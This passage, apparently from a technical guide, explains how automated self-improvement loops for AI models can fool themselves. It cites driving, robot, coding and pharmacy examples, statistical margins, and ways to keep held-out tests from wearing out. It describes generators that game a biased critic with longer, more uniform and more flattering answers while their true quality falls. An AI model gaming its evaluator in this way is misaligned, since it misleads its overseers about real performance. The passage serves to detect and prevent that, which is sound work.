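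Over 45 rounds, the classifier kept 13 new robot models. The sealed test showed that one of them was worse than the model it replaced and that the classifier had rejected three real improvements.

A second problem in the driving simulations was that real improvement on the loop's own test scenes did not always carry over to new conditions. The researchers trained a model on scenes from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore and tested it on scenes from Boston. The loop's critic kept three new models, and all three drove worse in Boston. A better critic cannot fix this. In further runs from a stronger starting model, even perfectly accurate scores on the loop's own test scenes would have led it to keep 8 of 15 models that did worse in Boston. The medicines company should therefore take some of its held-out questions from a source other than its own helpline, such as a hospital ward.

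A sealed judge prevents bad decisions but does not always lead to the best final model. In a driving loop designed to improve, using a sealed judge raised the score in the unseen city from 0.638 to 0.674, while using the loop's own critic raised it to only 0.649. Using true scores on the loop's own scenes raised it further, to 0.689, because improvements on those scenes carried over to the unseen city and the sealed test left some small improvements undecided. The robot loops finished with similar average gains whichever judge was used. The case for sealing is therefore strongest when a critic is easy to fool or conditions are likely to change.

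### When every accepted step makes things worse

A limited test can approve a series of updates that each make the model worse, even if the test makes no scoring errors. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove this with programs that have a time limit. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but takes too long on all of them. Each update makes it fast on one task and breaks it on another:

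| Accepted updates | Solved within the limit | Solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. One test with a longer time limit would reveal the slow solutions and show that the updates had eliminated half of them.

Moser and colleagues also prove that no automatic check can accept every real improvement and nothing else if programs can call the check and run for unlimited time. Their proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself and works only if the check rejects it. A time limit rules out this construction, but the example in the table doesn't use the construction.

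For the medicines model, the limit might be conversation length. A critic that scores single answers cannot detect whether the generator has become worse at follow-up questions, as it did in Zhang's experiment. Having pharmacists assess 50 complete conversations would reveal such losses. This is too expensive to do every round, but the company could do it every third round. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly hidden losses could grow if the process proposing the updates adapted to the schedule of larger tests.

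### Choosing a round

With $n$ held-out questions and a pass rate of $p$, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 questions and a pass rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 4.9 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 52% could easily be chance.

Using the same questions each round makes comparisons more precise, because most answers will get the same verdict both times. Suppose that 64 of the 400 verdicts differ between two rounds, with 44 changing from unacceptable to acceptable and 20 the other way, for a net gain of 24 answers, or six percentage points. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur only about 0.2% of the time. If the split were 34 to 30 instead, the gain would be one percentage point and quite possibly luck.

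The following results are invented:

| Round | Critic's pass rate | Held-out pass rate | Gap (points) | Vendi score | Average words | Opens with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58% | 50% | 8 | 6.1 | 110 | 5% |
| 1 | 68% | 57% | 11 | 5.9 | 116 | 6% |
| 2 | 75% | 62% | 13 | 5.6 | 121 | 7% |
| **3** | 82% | **68%** | 14 | 5.4 | 127 | 8% |
| 4 | 89% | 67% | 22 | 4.2 | 158 | 17% |
| 5 | 94% | 60% | 34 | 2.9 | 204 | 31% |

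The critic's score rises throughout, but the company should choose round three. The gap grew in the first three rounds too, but the pharmacists were also accepting more answers, so there was no reason to stop. Round four is harder to judge. Its held-out result was only four answers lower than round three's, which could easily be chance, but the answers had become longer and more alike, and praise was twice as common, with no sign of a benefit. In round five the pharmacists accepted 32 fewer answers than in round three, a clear decline that fits a biased critic that helps at first and later does harm.

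The company could not have known all this at the end of round three, so it needs a rule written before the first round, such as "stop after two rounds without a confirmed improvement and return to the last confirmed model". After stopping, it can read the answers that the critic accepted but the pharmacists rejected, correct the policy or the critic, and start again from round three.

Long rounds also need checks along the way. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, using an automatic grader as critic. The model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, so saving only the last model would have lost the best one. In a longer series of short runs, returning to the best saved model each time and limiting the length of the next run gave a final success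 rate of 22%, compared with 12% without these measures.

Choosing the best saved model requires a measure that the loop cannot exploit. Huang and colleagues reviewed their driving runs and found that picking the models with the highest scores from the loop's own critic would have kept eight that were worse in the unseen city.

### How the held-out check wears out

Choosing a round by its held-out result makes that result a little too optimistic. Suppose the company compares ten models that would each satisfy pharmacists 60% of the time. If their chance errors on the 400 questions are independent, the best will score about 64% on average. The extra four points are due to luck and will disappear with new questions.

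The problem grows when earlier results guide later choices. If the company changes the temperature, sees the held-out score rise and keeps the change, information about those 400 questions has entered the loop, even though the generator never saw them. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the error from testing $k$ independently chosen models on $n$ items grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. When each choice can depend on earlier results, the error can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$. This faster rate is a worst case, and popular benchmarks have stayed more reliable than it suggests.

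A small evaluation set can quickly become unreliable with reuse. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that used the same 20 questions to suggest changes and to approve them. After ten rounds, its score on those questions had risen by an average of 24 points. On 100 separate test questions, the gain peaked at five points after one round and had become a two-point loss by round ten.

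One defence is to release only whether a candidate passed, not how well it did, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, add a stricter test that accounts for every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current candidate. They had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies types of forest, over 200 rounds and 30 runs. Keeping whichever change scored best on 2,000 reused items led to 75 false improvements, nearly a fifth of all those accepted. The stricter test accepted no false improvements. The final programs were equally good under both methods, so the false improvements did little lasting harm in this case.

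The strict guarantee also needs more data than the medicines company has. Suppose each round tests one new model and 16% of verdicts differ between models. By the formula from Sun and colleagues, the smallest gain that 400 questions can reliably confirm is then about 6.4 points in round one and 8.3 points in round three, after two accepted updates. The gain in round three of the invented example was six points, so the method would probably have rejected that round's update. Confirming a six-point gain in that round would take about 770 questions.

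For a loop of only five rounds, a cheaper solution is to set aside another 400 questions before round one as a second held-out set. The company gives them to someone who doesn't work on the loop, and nobody uses them until the company has chosen its final model. Pharmacists then compare that model with the starting generator on these questions once, without knowing which model wrote which answer. If the round-three model scored 68% on the first set and 65% on the reserve set, the company should report 65%.

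If the reserve shows no improvement, the company should not test rounds two and four on it and pick the better one, because the reserve would then have the same problem as the first set. The company can use the old questions to find out what went wrong, but it needs new ones before it tests another final model.
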